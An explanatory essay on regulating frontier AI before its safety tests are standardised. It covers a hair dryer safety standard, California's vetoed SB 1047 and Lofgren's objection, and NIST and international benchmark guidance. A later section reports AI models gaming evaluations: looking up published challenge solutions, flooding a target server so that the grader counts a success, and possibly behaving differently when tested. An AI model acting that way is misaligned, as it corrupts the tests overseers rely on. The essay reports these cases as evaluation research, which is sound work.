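# Regulating frontier AI before its safety tests are standardised

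## What a safety standard consists of

Laws in the European Union and several American states require developers of the most capable AI models to assess whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. Critics object that there are few agreed methods for making that assessment and almost no agreed pass marks. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, made an early version of this objection in a 2024 letter opposing a state bill. Defenders answer that a government that waits for the standards may never act.

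Much of this dispute depends on what "standard" means, and people on both sides use the word loosely, so some definitions are needed first.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. An evaluation is any systematic test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as a set of exam questions or a trial in which novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. A benchmark score alone does not show whether a model is safe to release.

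A technical standard is a document that sets requirements or a test method. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, adds that the document must be "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A company's own safety policy does not meet that definition, and neither does a benchmark, even if many companies report their scores on it. A test method is a procedure written precisely enough that two competent testers should get the same result. A threshold is the result at which a duty begins or a product fails. Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product or organisation meets a standard. Electropedia's definition of the term covers testing, inspection and certification, as well as accreditation of the bodies that do this work. According to *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the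 US government's standards agency, NIST, the process is meant to give buyers, sellers and regulators confidence that products meet specific requirements.

### The six parts, in a hair dryer

A safety standard that works in practice joins six things together:

1. a named hazard;
2. a quantity that tracks the hazard;
3. a test method with a known error;
4. a threshold;
5. a competent tester;
6. a legal consequence for failing.

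The published standard usually covers the hazard, the quantity to be measured, the test method and the threshold. Accreditation schemes typically determine who does the testing, and legislation typically sets the consequences of the result. The American rules on hand-held hair dryers contain all six elements.

A hair dryer can electrocute people. It blows air across a bare, electrically live coil, and people use it beside sinks and baths. If it falls into the water while plugged in, current can flow through the water and anyone who is in it or reaches for the dryer. *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011), a rule of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, gives 110 reported deaths of this kind from 1980 to 1986, an average of 15.7 a year.

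The quantity is leakage current, the difference between the current that enters the dryer through the cord and the current that returns through it. In normal use the two are equal, but less current returns when some escapes through water or a person. A circuit interrupter in the plug compares them continuously and cuts the power when the difference grows too large. Another design runs a third wire up the cord to detect water inside the dryer. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. It is high here because the plug detects the leaking current that can kill a person.

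The threshold is six milliamperes, according to Falvey, Chao and Pollitzer (2010), in *Substantial Product Hazard List*, the briefing that Commission staff prepared before the rule. The number is based on how the body responds to current. In 1943 Charles Dalziel published experiments on "let-go" current, the most current a person can receive and still release a gripped conductor. Jiang (2023), in *Study of High-Frequency Spectrum for 120 V Household Appliances*, uses those results to compare the limits for household interrupters. The general standard for interrupters also requires that the device not trip below four milliamperes, because a plug that kept cutting out for no reason would be of little use.

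UL 859, a safety standard written by the private testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL), specifies the test conditions. The dryer is live, with its switch on or off, and sits in water that has a conductive path to ground. A test method also needs a known error. According to *Interlaboratory Study Program*, from ASTM, another American standards body, every ASTM test method must state its precision and bias. Precision covers repeatability, the spread among results from one laboratory, and reproducibility, the spread among results from different laboratories. Bias is the systematic gap between the average of many results and an accepted reference value.

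Suppose one laboratory finds that a plug trips at five milliamperes and passes it, while another finds that the same plug trips at seven and fails it. Unless somebody has measured how much laboratories usually differ, the manufacturer cannot tell whether the plug is faulty or one of the laboratories is wrong. Bias is even harder to establish because, as ASTM notes, doing so requires an accepted reference value. Electrical laboratories have reference values for current, but there is none for how much an AI model would help a person trying to make a pathogen.

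The competent testers are private laboratories. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, recognises each laboratory for specific test standards, and the laboratories put their own registered marks on the products they certify. When the Commission proposed its hair dryer rule in 2010, UL's directory listed 16 suppliers whose dryers met UL 859, and its competitor Intertek's directory listed another 42.

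The legal consequence came last, in 2011, when the Commission wrote the immersion section of UL 859 into federal regulation. eCFR's *Products deemed to be substantial product hazards*, the online text of the current rules, still cites it. CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers* explains that the Commission can order the manufacturer or seller of an unprotected dryer to repair it, replace it or refund the price, and that the authorities must refuse to let it into the country. The rule does not itself require manufacturers to test or certify anything, and an inspector can check a dryer by looking for the large block-shaped plug.

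UL's first immersion protection requirement for hair dryers took effect in 1987 and covered only dryers that were plugged in but switched off. Reported deaths fell to 9.75 a year. From 1991 the protection also had to work with the dryer switched on, and deaths fell to 1.71 a year through 1997 and to 0.3 a year over the following decade. Some of that decline had other causes, since public warnings about hair dryers and bathtubs had begun in the early 1980s and more homes were fitting interrupters in their own wiring. But according to the staff analysis in Falvey and colleagues, electrocutions from all consumer products fell by 36% between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, while those from hair dryers in water fell by more than 90%. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) controls for the number of dryers in use and the number of homes with interrupters.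 It attributes a 96.6% cut in the death rate to the standard, or about 280 deaths prevented from 1987 to 2007.

Critics of AI testing laws have this order of events in mind, with the standard coming first and the law after. Under the 2008 statute behind the rule, the Commission could list a hazard only if a voluntary standard already dealt with it, the standard had reduced injuries, and most of the market complied. By the time it issued the rule, the Commission put compliance above 95%, and the law confirmed a practice that was two decades old.

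Still, the Commission acted before 2011. In 2002 its compliance office told manufacturers and importers that it regarded any unprotected consumer dryer as a substantial hazard, and there were 30 recalls between 1991 and the drafting of the rule. It could do this because it already had a general power over defective products and could cite the voluntary standard. Hair dryers are also a very easy case for a regulator. Falvey and colleagues describe a mature industry with little innovation, in which three firms made 92% of sales.

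### Three meanings of "no standards"

Someone who says there are no standards for testing frontier models may mean any of three things, and the right reply depends on which.

They may mean that there is no agreed test method. Two competent teams can test the same model and get different results because they worded the questions differently, gave the model different tools or allowed it more attempts, and they have no recognised document to settle who was right. This is the most serious version of the complaint, because if a law makes a duty depend on a test result, and the result depends on who ran the test, developers cannot know in advance whether they comply. The US government has started work on the problem. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of the government's AI testing centre, lists the centre's tasks, which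 include developing evaluation methods with other agencies and helping industry write voluntary standards. NIST has also begun to issue guidance on running benchmarks.

They may mean instead that there is no agreed threshold. Even if every expert accepted a trial in which a model raised novices' success at some dangerous laboratory procedure from 10% to 20%, the question of whether to allow the model's release would still be open. More experiments would not settle it, because the answer depends on how much risk a society will accept and in exchange for what. A legislature can choose a threshold, but without evidence like Dalziel's physiological data, the threshold will be partly arbitrary, and developers will have grounds to say so.

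Or they may mean that there is no agreed management process setting out who in a company is responsible for safety, when tests take place, what records the company keeps and who can stop a release. The complaint is weakest on this reading, since general documents of this kind exist. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets them. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, from the same year, gives similar advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). It is voluntary, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out. Both documents cover how an organisation handles risk, not whether a given model is safe. Neither sets a test for dangerous capabilities or a result that a model must not exceed, so a company could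 follow either one carefully and still release a dangerous model.

Even the management documents leave gaps for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for letting outsiders examine a developer's confidential information as "nascent". They report that developers usually grant this access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. Of the six parts of a standard, this problem concerns the competent tester, so a better benchmark would not fix it.

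The three complaints also apply to different kinds of law. A law that bans models above a certain score needs both a method and a threshold. A law that requires a company to write down its safety procedure and follow it can work without either, but it leaves the company to decide how strict the procedure is.

### How standards come about, and how long it takes

Most standards begin as industry practice. Firms deal with a hazard in different ways, some of which work better than others, and eventually somebody proposes writing down the best. According to AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, the proposer has to show that the work is necessary, for example because the market needs it. A committee then drafts the text, circulates it, and revises it until there is consensus, meaning that any remaining objections are few or minor.

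Under the common rulebook of the two main international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2026), two-thirds of the committee members voting must approve a new project, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must commit experts to it. The text then passes through a working draft, a committee draft, an enquiry draft and a final draft before publication. If a project has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, the central office cancels it, though the office can grant one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results on a new test does not count towards the limit. A committee can register a subject that is not ready, such as an emerging technology, as a preliminary item with no target date, but the item lapses if it has not become a formal proposal within 24 months.

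Small additions to established standards can also take years, as in a case Jiang describes. Newer household appliances use electronic motor drives that leak current at high frequencies, but UL's standard for interrupters set requirements only at the mains frequency of 60 hertz. Homeowners' interrupters began cutting out for no apparent reason, and in UL's laboratory one refrigerator had trouble with six of the ten interrupter models tested. Task groups of appliance makers, electrical manufacturers and UL took up the problem. High-frequency leakage was only one hypothesis about the cause, so they had to test it before they could write a requirement. Testing was under way in late 2019. By April 2023 the committee for one standard had agreed to add one new test, and the matching requirements for the interrupters were still in preparation.

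Citation in law adds more time. In the European Union, the Commission asks the European standards bodies for a "harmonised" standard to support a law, checks the result and cites it in the Official Journal, after which companies can use it to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) gives an average of six years for the whole process, including three for drafting and reaching consensus. CEN and CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026), a statement from two of those standards bodies, gives a total of 6.1 years. Drafting takes 3.1 of those years when the text originates in Europe and 4.4 when it builds on ISO and IEC work. The two bodies were responding to a claim, made at a European Parliament committee, that a standard takes eight years on average, so they had a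 reason to prefer a lower figure, but the six-year total comes from the Commission.

These averages cover all kinds of products, including many whose hazards engineers have understood for decades. The European Commission concludes that the system struggles to deliver for emerging technologies. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, a model leaves the frontier once it is more than a year behind the best. If progress continues, a standard requested today and delivered at the average pace would arrive about five years after today's leading models had left the frontier, so the committee would have to write its test for models that nobody has built yet.

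## California's SB 1047: a duty tied to guidance not yet written

Lofgren's letter concerned Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The California legislature passed it that August and the governor vetoed it a month later, so no court interpreted it and no developer tested a model under it. The bill changed a good deal during the debate, so some of each side's claims were true of some versions but not others.

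### Who had to test, and for what

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who trained such a model further, known as fine-tuning, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify when the committee examined the bill in June 2024, so it knew of no existing model that the bill would cover.

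Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The definition included other harms of similar gravity, but excluded any harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

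The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, including a testing procedure, before training a model. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, and it had to explain how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, such as someone removing its safeguards. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep a record of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

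The state's Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million minimum, a first penalty could reach $10 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a violation before it did any damage.

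Compared with the hair dryer rule, the bill named its hazards and attached a legal consequence, but it let each developer choose what to measure, how to test it and what threshold to set. Requiring repeatable tests would have produced good records but would not have made results comparable between companies.

### From "implement" to "consider"

The guidance was supposed to fill part of that gap, and its legal force fell sharply between February and August.

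| Version (2024) | Guidance the bill referred to | What the developer had to do with it | What the tests had to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, as introduced | NIST and a new state office; industry best practice; standards bodies | Implement all of it | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
| 16 April | NIST and the state office; industry best practice | Implement all of it | The same |
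| 5 June | The same | Implement all of it | Give "reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability |
| 18 June, committee amendments | The state office, NIST and other reputable standards bodies | Consider it | Give reasonable assurance that the model poses no unreasonable risk |
| August, final | Industry best practice; the US AI Safety Institute, NIST, a state agency and other reputable standards bodies | Consider it | Take "reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model poses an unreasonable risk |

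The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), used the term "covered guidance" for all these sources. Its definition of best practice included the testing procedures of developers of comparable models and anything that experts in universities or nonprofits commonly recognised. The April version dropped those experts and the standards bodies, but kept the instruction to implement everything that remained.

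Early versions of the bill required developers to implement guidance that did not yet exist. This was easy to obey at first because there was nothing to implement, but guidance could appear later with any content and would bind developers immediately. Industry best practices did exist, but they varied between companies, and a developer could not have known which ones counted or what to do when two conflicted. Until August, the bill also required a senior officer to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury.

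The California Legislature's text of 5 June softened the testing duty by explaining that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Two weeks later the Assembly committee deleted the term "covered guidance" and the duty to implement it, substituting that developers "shall consider applicable guidance". LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a legislation tracker, dates the next amended version to 20 June. Lofgren wrote on 7 August, after both changes.

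The last large change followed her letter. In July, Anthropic, which the bill would probably have covered, had written to ask that the state hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused rather than enforce the rules before any harm occurred (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Wiener announced amendments on 15 August, and the sponsors' summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, says that one of them replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Reasonable assurance depends on what the developer can show about the model, while reasonable care depends on how the developer behaved, so a company that ran the best available tests and got an unclear answer might fail the first standard and still meet the second. However, the bill still banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, and the wording of that ban made no exception for developers that had been careful.

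Under the final bill, the guidance's only direct effect was that developers had to consider it. Ignoring it would have been a violation, but departing from it was not in itself a breach, and following it was no defence. The bill also listed four things for a court to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. The final list mentions neither NIST nor any guidance, although THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described reasonable care as including adherence to NIST safety standards.

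The bill required a state agency to issue binding rules for auditors by January 2027, along with its own guidance on preventing critical harms. Both had to be consistent with whatever NIST and the AI Safety Institute had published, so federal advice that a developer was free to reject could have reached it indirectly, through its auditor. Audits were to start in January 2026, up to a year before the audit rules were due, so the first auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow.

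### Lofgren's objection and Wiener's reply

The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published the letter from Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. She wrote that AI safety research was in its infancy and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". Yet the bill, she argued, required firms to adhere to voluntary guidance from industry and NIST that "does not yet exist", and based its liability provisions on that guidance. In particular, there were no standardised evaluations that would let a developer confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm. She concluded that the requirements were premature, doubted that they would protect the public, and said the legislature should put the bill aside for further study.

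She was right about the evaluations, and Wiener's reply did not name a standardised one. Her objection applied more strongly to the bill as it stood that day than to the final text. The committee's June wording required a protocol to identify specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" of safety, which a developer could hardly do if nobody knew which tests were sufficient. The August wording required only a procedure that took reasonable care to find out.

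Her account of the liability was weaker. The word "adhere" fits the versions before the committee's amendments, when developers had to implement the guidance. Even in those versions, liability did not depend only on guidance, because the bill separately prohibited developers from going ahead despite an unreasonable risk, and a court could have applied that prohibition even if NIST had never published any guidance.

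Eight California members of Congress, including Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August, the day of Wiener's amendments. They said the bill created economic risks "with very little public safety benefit", as quoted in Government Technology. Business groups also made the standards argument. The L.A. Area Chamber (2024) opposed the bill because of its "lack of developed technical standards and guidance", wording very close to Lofgren's.

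Early versions of the bill exempted a developer from most of the duties if it determined, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capability. But a developer has to train a model before testing it, so the California Chamber of Commerce, in an objection quoted by the Assembly committee, called the provision a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. The Chamber exaggerated the effect, since a company without the exemption could still train its model if it accepted the other duties. The committee agreed that the exemption made no sense and removed it. Part of the problem remained, because the final bill still required a testing procedure before training, when the developer could only guess what the model would be able to do. The developer could revise the procedure later, and had to review the protocol every year.

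The trade association NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) complained that the harms were "entirely theoretical", as nobody had used a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties. The people who wrote the hair dryer standard could learn from 110 deaths and count whether deaths fell afterwards. No such record exists for catastrophic AI risk, and none ever will if the rules work. That makes the rules hard to calibrate, but it is a poor reason to delay them until there is a record.

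Four days after Lofgren's letter, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the duty was modest. Developers of the largest models had to test for the capability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps if they found it. On the missing guidance, he pointed to a detailed NIST draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, published that July, and to the largest developers' earlier promises to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul to run such tests. He argued that referring to NIST and industry practice in general terms would let the bill's framework evolve with the field, and that if lawmakers insisted on waiting until standards were completely clear, they would "never enact any legislation at all".

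The NIST draft rebuts the claim that nothing existed. But Wiener conceded that NIST had not issued final guidance, and a discussion of best practices falls far short of a procedure that gives two laboratories the same answer. The companies' promises support his case better than the draft does. A developer that promised in Seoul to run a test weakens its case against the bill if it then calls the same test impossible. Still, a company that makes a voluntary promise chooses its own test and judges the result itself, whereas under the bill a court could have judged it.

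Waiting for a standard does not always mean never regulating, since the hair dryer standard did arrive and the federal rule followed it. For frontier models, though, it comes closer to that. European standards take six years on average, so each test would arrive after the models it covered were out of date, and a legislature that waited would still have no tests for current ones.

Supporters could also reply that the bill did not make following the guidance compulsory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, read the amended text in much the same way. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), he listed among its advantages that companies had to adopt some safety protocol "whose details are up to them" and be honest about it. The charge that the bill forced firms to obey unwritten rules therefore fails. But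 if the details were up to the companies, the guidance constrained them little, and they were left with the general duty to take reasonable care.

If NIST had recommended a test and a company had judged it uninformative, recorded its reasons and run another, the company would have met its duty to consider the guidance. But if a disaster had followed, the Attorney General's lawyers would have shown the jury the recommendation, and if most competitors had adopted NIST's test, the comparison with their protocols would also have counted against the company. Most legal departments would therefore have advised running both tests. A duty to consider guidance leaves developers free to depart from it, but doing so becomes riskier as the guidance becomes more settled.

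### Reasonable care without a code

Courts have long applied reasonable care to dangers that no code addresses. The standard American example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals case from 1932. Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led a prudent captain to take shelter, as other tugs did. No law required tugs to carry a receiver, and most tug companies did not supply one. The court still held the tugs liable because radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and it said that a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. SB 1047 followed this approach by making the comparison with other developers relevant but not conclusive. Courts usually treat voluntary codes the same way, so they would probably have admitted NIST's guidance as evidence even though it was not on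 the list.

In a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, the same judge, Learned Hand, expressed the idea as a formula. A party is careless if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

B < P × L

Suppose a $200,000 test would reliably prevent a loss of $500 million, the bill's own figure. If the chance of the harm is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $500,000 and a careful developer runs the test. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the expected loss is $5,000 and the formula does not require the test. Whether the formula requires it therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure, which is another form of Lofgren's objection. The judges in the tug case had an easier task because they knew what the forecasts had said and what a prudent captain would have done on hearing them.

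A court could still decide a case, with a jury choosing between experts on each side. But the jury would usually decide after the harm, and the developer needs to know before release whether it has tested enough. In most fields, this uncertainty shrinks as cases accumulate and companies learn what courts expect, but catastrophes will hopefully be too rare for that. Without a standard, a duty of reasonable care therefore works much better for assigning blame than for telling an engineer when to stop testing.

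### Fair notice and borrowed rules

Two constitutional doctrines limit how vague such a law can be and who can fill in its details.

Under the fair notice doctrine, a law must state its requirements clearly enough for people to comply. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against broadcasters because the regulator had changed its policy after the programmes aired. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation with civil penalties, partly because businesses can study the law and ask the regulator what it means. The final bill's standard, "reasonable care", is also among the most familiar phrases in American law. A fair notice challenge to that bill would probably have failed, especially as it applied only to companies able to spend $100 million on computing power.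 The February version was more vulnerable to a challenge because it required developers to implement "all" of an undefined body of best practice and to certify that they had done so.

Under the second doctrine, on delegation, a legislature can leave details to others but cannot hand over law-making itself. Courts are most suspicious when the recipient is private. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down an act that let a majority of coal producers and miners fix working hours for the rest. California's courts ask whether lawmakers made the basic policy choice and provided safeguards against abuse. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's supreme court accepted a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in one city to pay in Los Angeles, reasoning that Los Angeles had no motive to overpay its own staff.

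The first version of SB 1047 would have been in tension with these cases. It would have made competitors' testing procedures, and whatever private standards bodies later published, part of a company's legal duties. A large developer might well have had a motive to set practices that smaller rivals could not afford. The federal hair dryer rule raised less difficulty because UL's text already existed and the Commission could read it before making it law. Most of the problem with SB 1047 went away once the bill asked developers only to consider outside guidance. But the bill still required California's audit rules to be consistent with federal guidance, including guidance not yet written. NIST is a public body, but it does not answer to California, so the state would have given the federal government some control over its audits. The AI Safety Institute that the bill named is now called CAISI.

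### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict rules to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

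Newsom came closer to Lofgren's position when he asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and pointed to the guidance that the AI Safety Institute was developing. But he did not say that the state should wait for that guidance, or that the bill's tests did not exist. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, said that developers must adopt safety protocols, and accepted that the state might need to act without Congress. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the veto, repeated that any framework should rest on empirical data, and added that the matter belonged at the federal level.

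Newsom preferred to judge a system by its "actual risks" rather than its size, but to do that the state would have needed the evaluations that Lofgren said nobody had. He did not mention this difficulty in his message. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, and the Assembly committee had warned that a model below the bill's threshold might one day be capable of a critical harm. But a developer can count operations and add up its computing costs, and an auditor can check both. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which analyses SB 53, the narrower bill Wiener introduced the following year.

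## Benchmarks and the first official guidance on running them

Some of the guidance that Lofgren found missing in 2024 appeared in 2026. NIST published a draft on running benchmarks in January and a report on the statistics of benchmark scores in February. In July, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its own guidance. These documents are the best available record of what official testers agree on. All three are voluntary, and none sets a pass mark. The January and July documents, which tell evaluators how to run a test, cover only automated benchmarks, in which software or another AI model grades the answers.

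### What NIST asks evaluators to do

NIST's testing centre, CAISSI (then called CAISI), wrote the January draft, NIST AI 800-2, mainly for technical staff at developers, at companies that deploy models and at outside evaluators. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

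Under the draft, evaluators first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They then choose a benchmark and record whether it measures this directly or only stands in for it. Next they fix the protocol, which covers the wording of the prompts, the model's tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI singles out internet access as an important choice because a model can look up the answers. After running and debugging the test, evaluators report the score with a margin of error, share the details and claim no more than the test supports.

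The draft covers only one of the six parts of a safety standard, the test method, and does not prescribe a particular method. If two laboratories follow the draft and document their choices, a reader can see why their scores differ, but the draft does not establish which score to use.

NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups asked NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds that a system is harmful or unfit for its purpose. They were concerned with discrimination, but the lack of such advice also matters for catastrophic risk. The Alliance had also tested how language models recommend houses, and its staff read the raw output and found errors that the automated scoring had missed.

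By October 2026 NIST had still not announced a final version. Its list of AI news doesn't include one, and the latest entry there is that month's practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The institutes' July guidance links to the initial draft.

In August NIST issued another draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment to suit an organisation's own goals (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). That is sensible for a hospital or a bank choosing software, but it does little for a regulator comparing two developers, since each could build a different assessment.

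### Four ways a score can mislead

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths word problems OpenAI published in 2021, illustrates the main issues the guidance is meant to address.

Construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is meant to measure, is much harder to establish for an AI benchmark than for a safety test of a hair dryer. People often cite GSM8K scores as evidence that a model can reason. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer does not show which skill failed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) judged GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths but a weaker basis for claims about logical reasoning.

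GSM8K is better than many benchmarks. In a review led from the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them by keyword and with an AI model. Twenty-nine experts then read the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

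The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it covers little of the testing developers now do for dangerous capabilities. The experts also agreed only moderately. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, their agreement score averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the government institutes put several items from the review's checklist into their July guidance almost word for word.

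The second problem is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the questions or answers, or material close to them, before or during the test. Anyone can download GSM8K, so its questions can easily end up in training data. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason.

A model can also cheat while the test is running, for example by looking up the answers. In 2025 CAISI searched its own records for cases of cheating, and NIST published the findings. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, in which the model has to recover a secret string. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved challenges by finding published solutions online three times, and its predecessor o3 did so once. On CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a known software flaw, but OpenAI's GPT-4o flooded one target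 server with random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted that as a success. CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common.

Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which causes a false alarm on a test of dangerous skills. It is a worse problem on a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because a model that has learned the test questions will look safer than it is.

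The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST opened a testing service that runs models on hidden data, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The service began by testing models that handle both images and text on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. But outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive material such as test questions on biological or chemical weapons. Under that approach, readers would have to trust the tester on the most important results.

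The third problem is saturation, when scores get so high that a benchmark no longer separates the best models. The best system in the original GSM8K paper solved a little over half of the test problems. By 2024 several leading models scored above 95%. A saturated test of a dangerous skill can still show that a model has the skill, but not how much more capable the next model is. GSM8K became nearly useless for comparing leading models in about three years, half the average time it takes to develop a European harmonised standard.

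The fourth is elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. In 2022 researchers at Google tested their PaLM model on the GSM8K problems with two kinds of prompt. It solved about 18% when the examples in the prompt showed only questions and answers, and about 57% when they also showed the working. A tester who used only the first kind would have missed most of the model's ability.

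If a law imposed duties on developers whose models scored above a certain level, a developer would gain by adjusting the prompts and settings badly. Evaluators can also adjust the prompts too much, until they suit the particular questions in the test. The institutes' guidance therefore suggests dividing a benchmark into three parts: a handful of questions to explore with, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and 20–30% that the evaluator does not look at until the final run.

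### What the institutes agreed, and what they left out

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science produced the July guidance. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the United States is a member. The members met in San Diego in December 2025, and the following February they published what NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called a preliminary consensus, along with a list of open questions. The network's full document, *Best Practice*, was ready for a meeting in Seoul in July.

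It builds on NIST's draft and is aimed at outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. Besides the advice on elicitation, it recommends that they run each question several times, keep full logs, and check an AI grader against human judgements on a sample of answers. It also warns that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and may detect this without mentioning it, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

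The Network is frank about the document's scope. It excludes the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who follows every step will have a score and no official advice on what it means. It also excludes several whole types of test:

- safeguard testing, in which testers try to get past a model's protections;
- agent evaluations, which test models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own;
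- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person compared with, say, an internet search.

Specialists' assessments of whether a model can do professional-level work are also out of scope, as are "open-world" evaluations, which the Network describes as an emerging field.

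These are the tests a law like SB 1047 would have needed most. Judging whether a model "materially enables" someone to make a weapon requires measuring uplift. Judging the risk of harm from a model acting with little human oversight requires testing agents and their propensities, and the bill's concern with people removing safeguards calls for safeguard testing. A benchmark can provide relevant evidence by showing that a model knows some virology, but that isn't enough for a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

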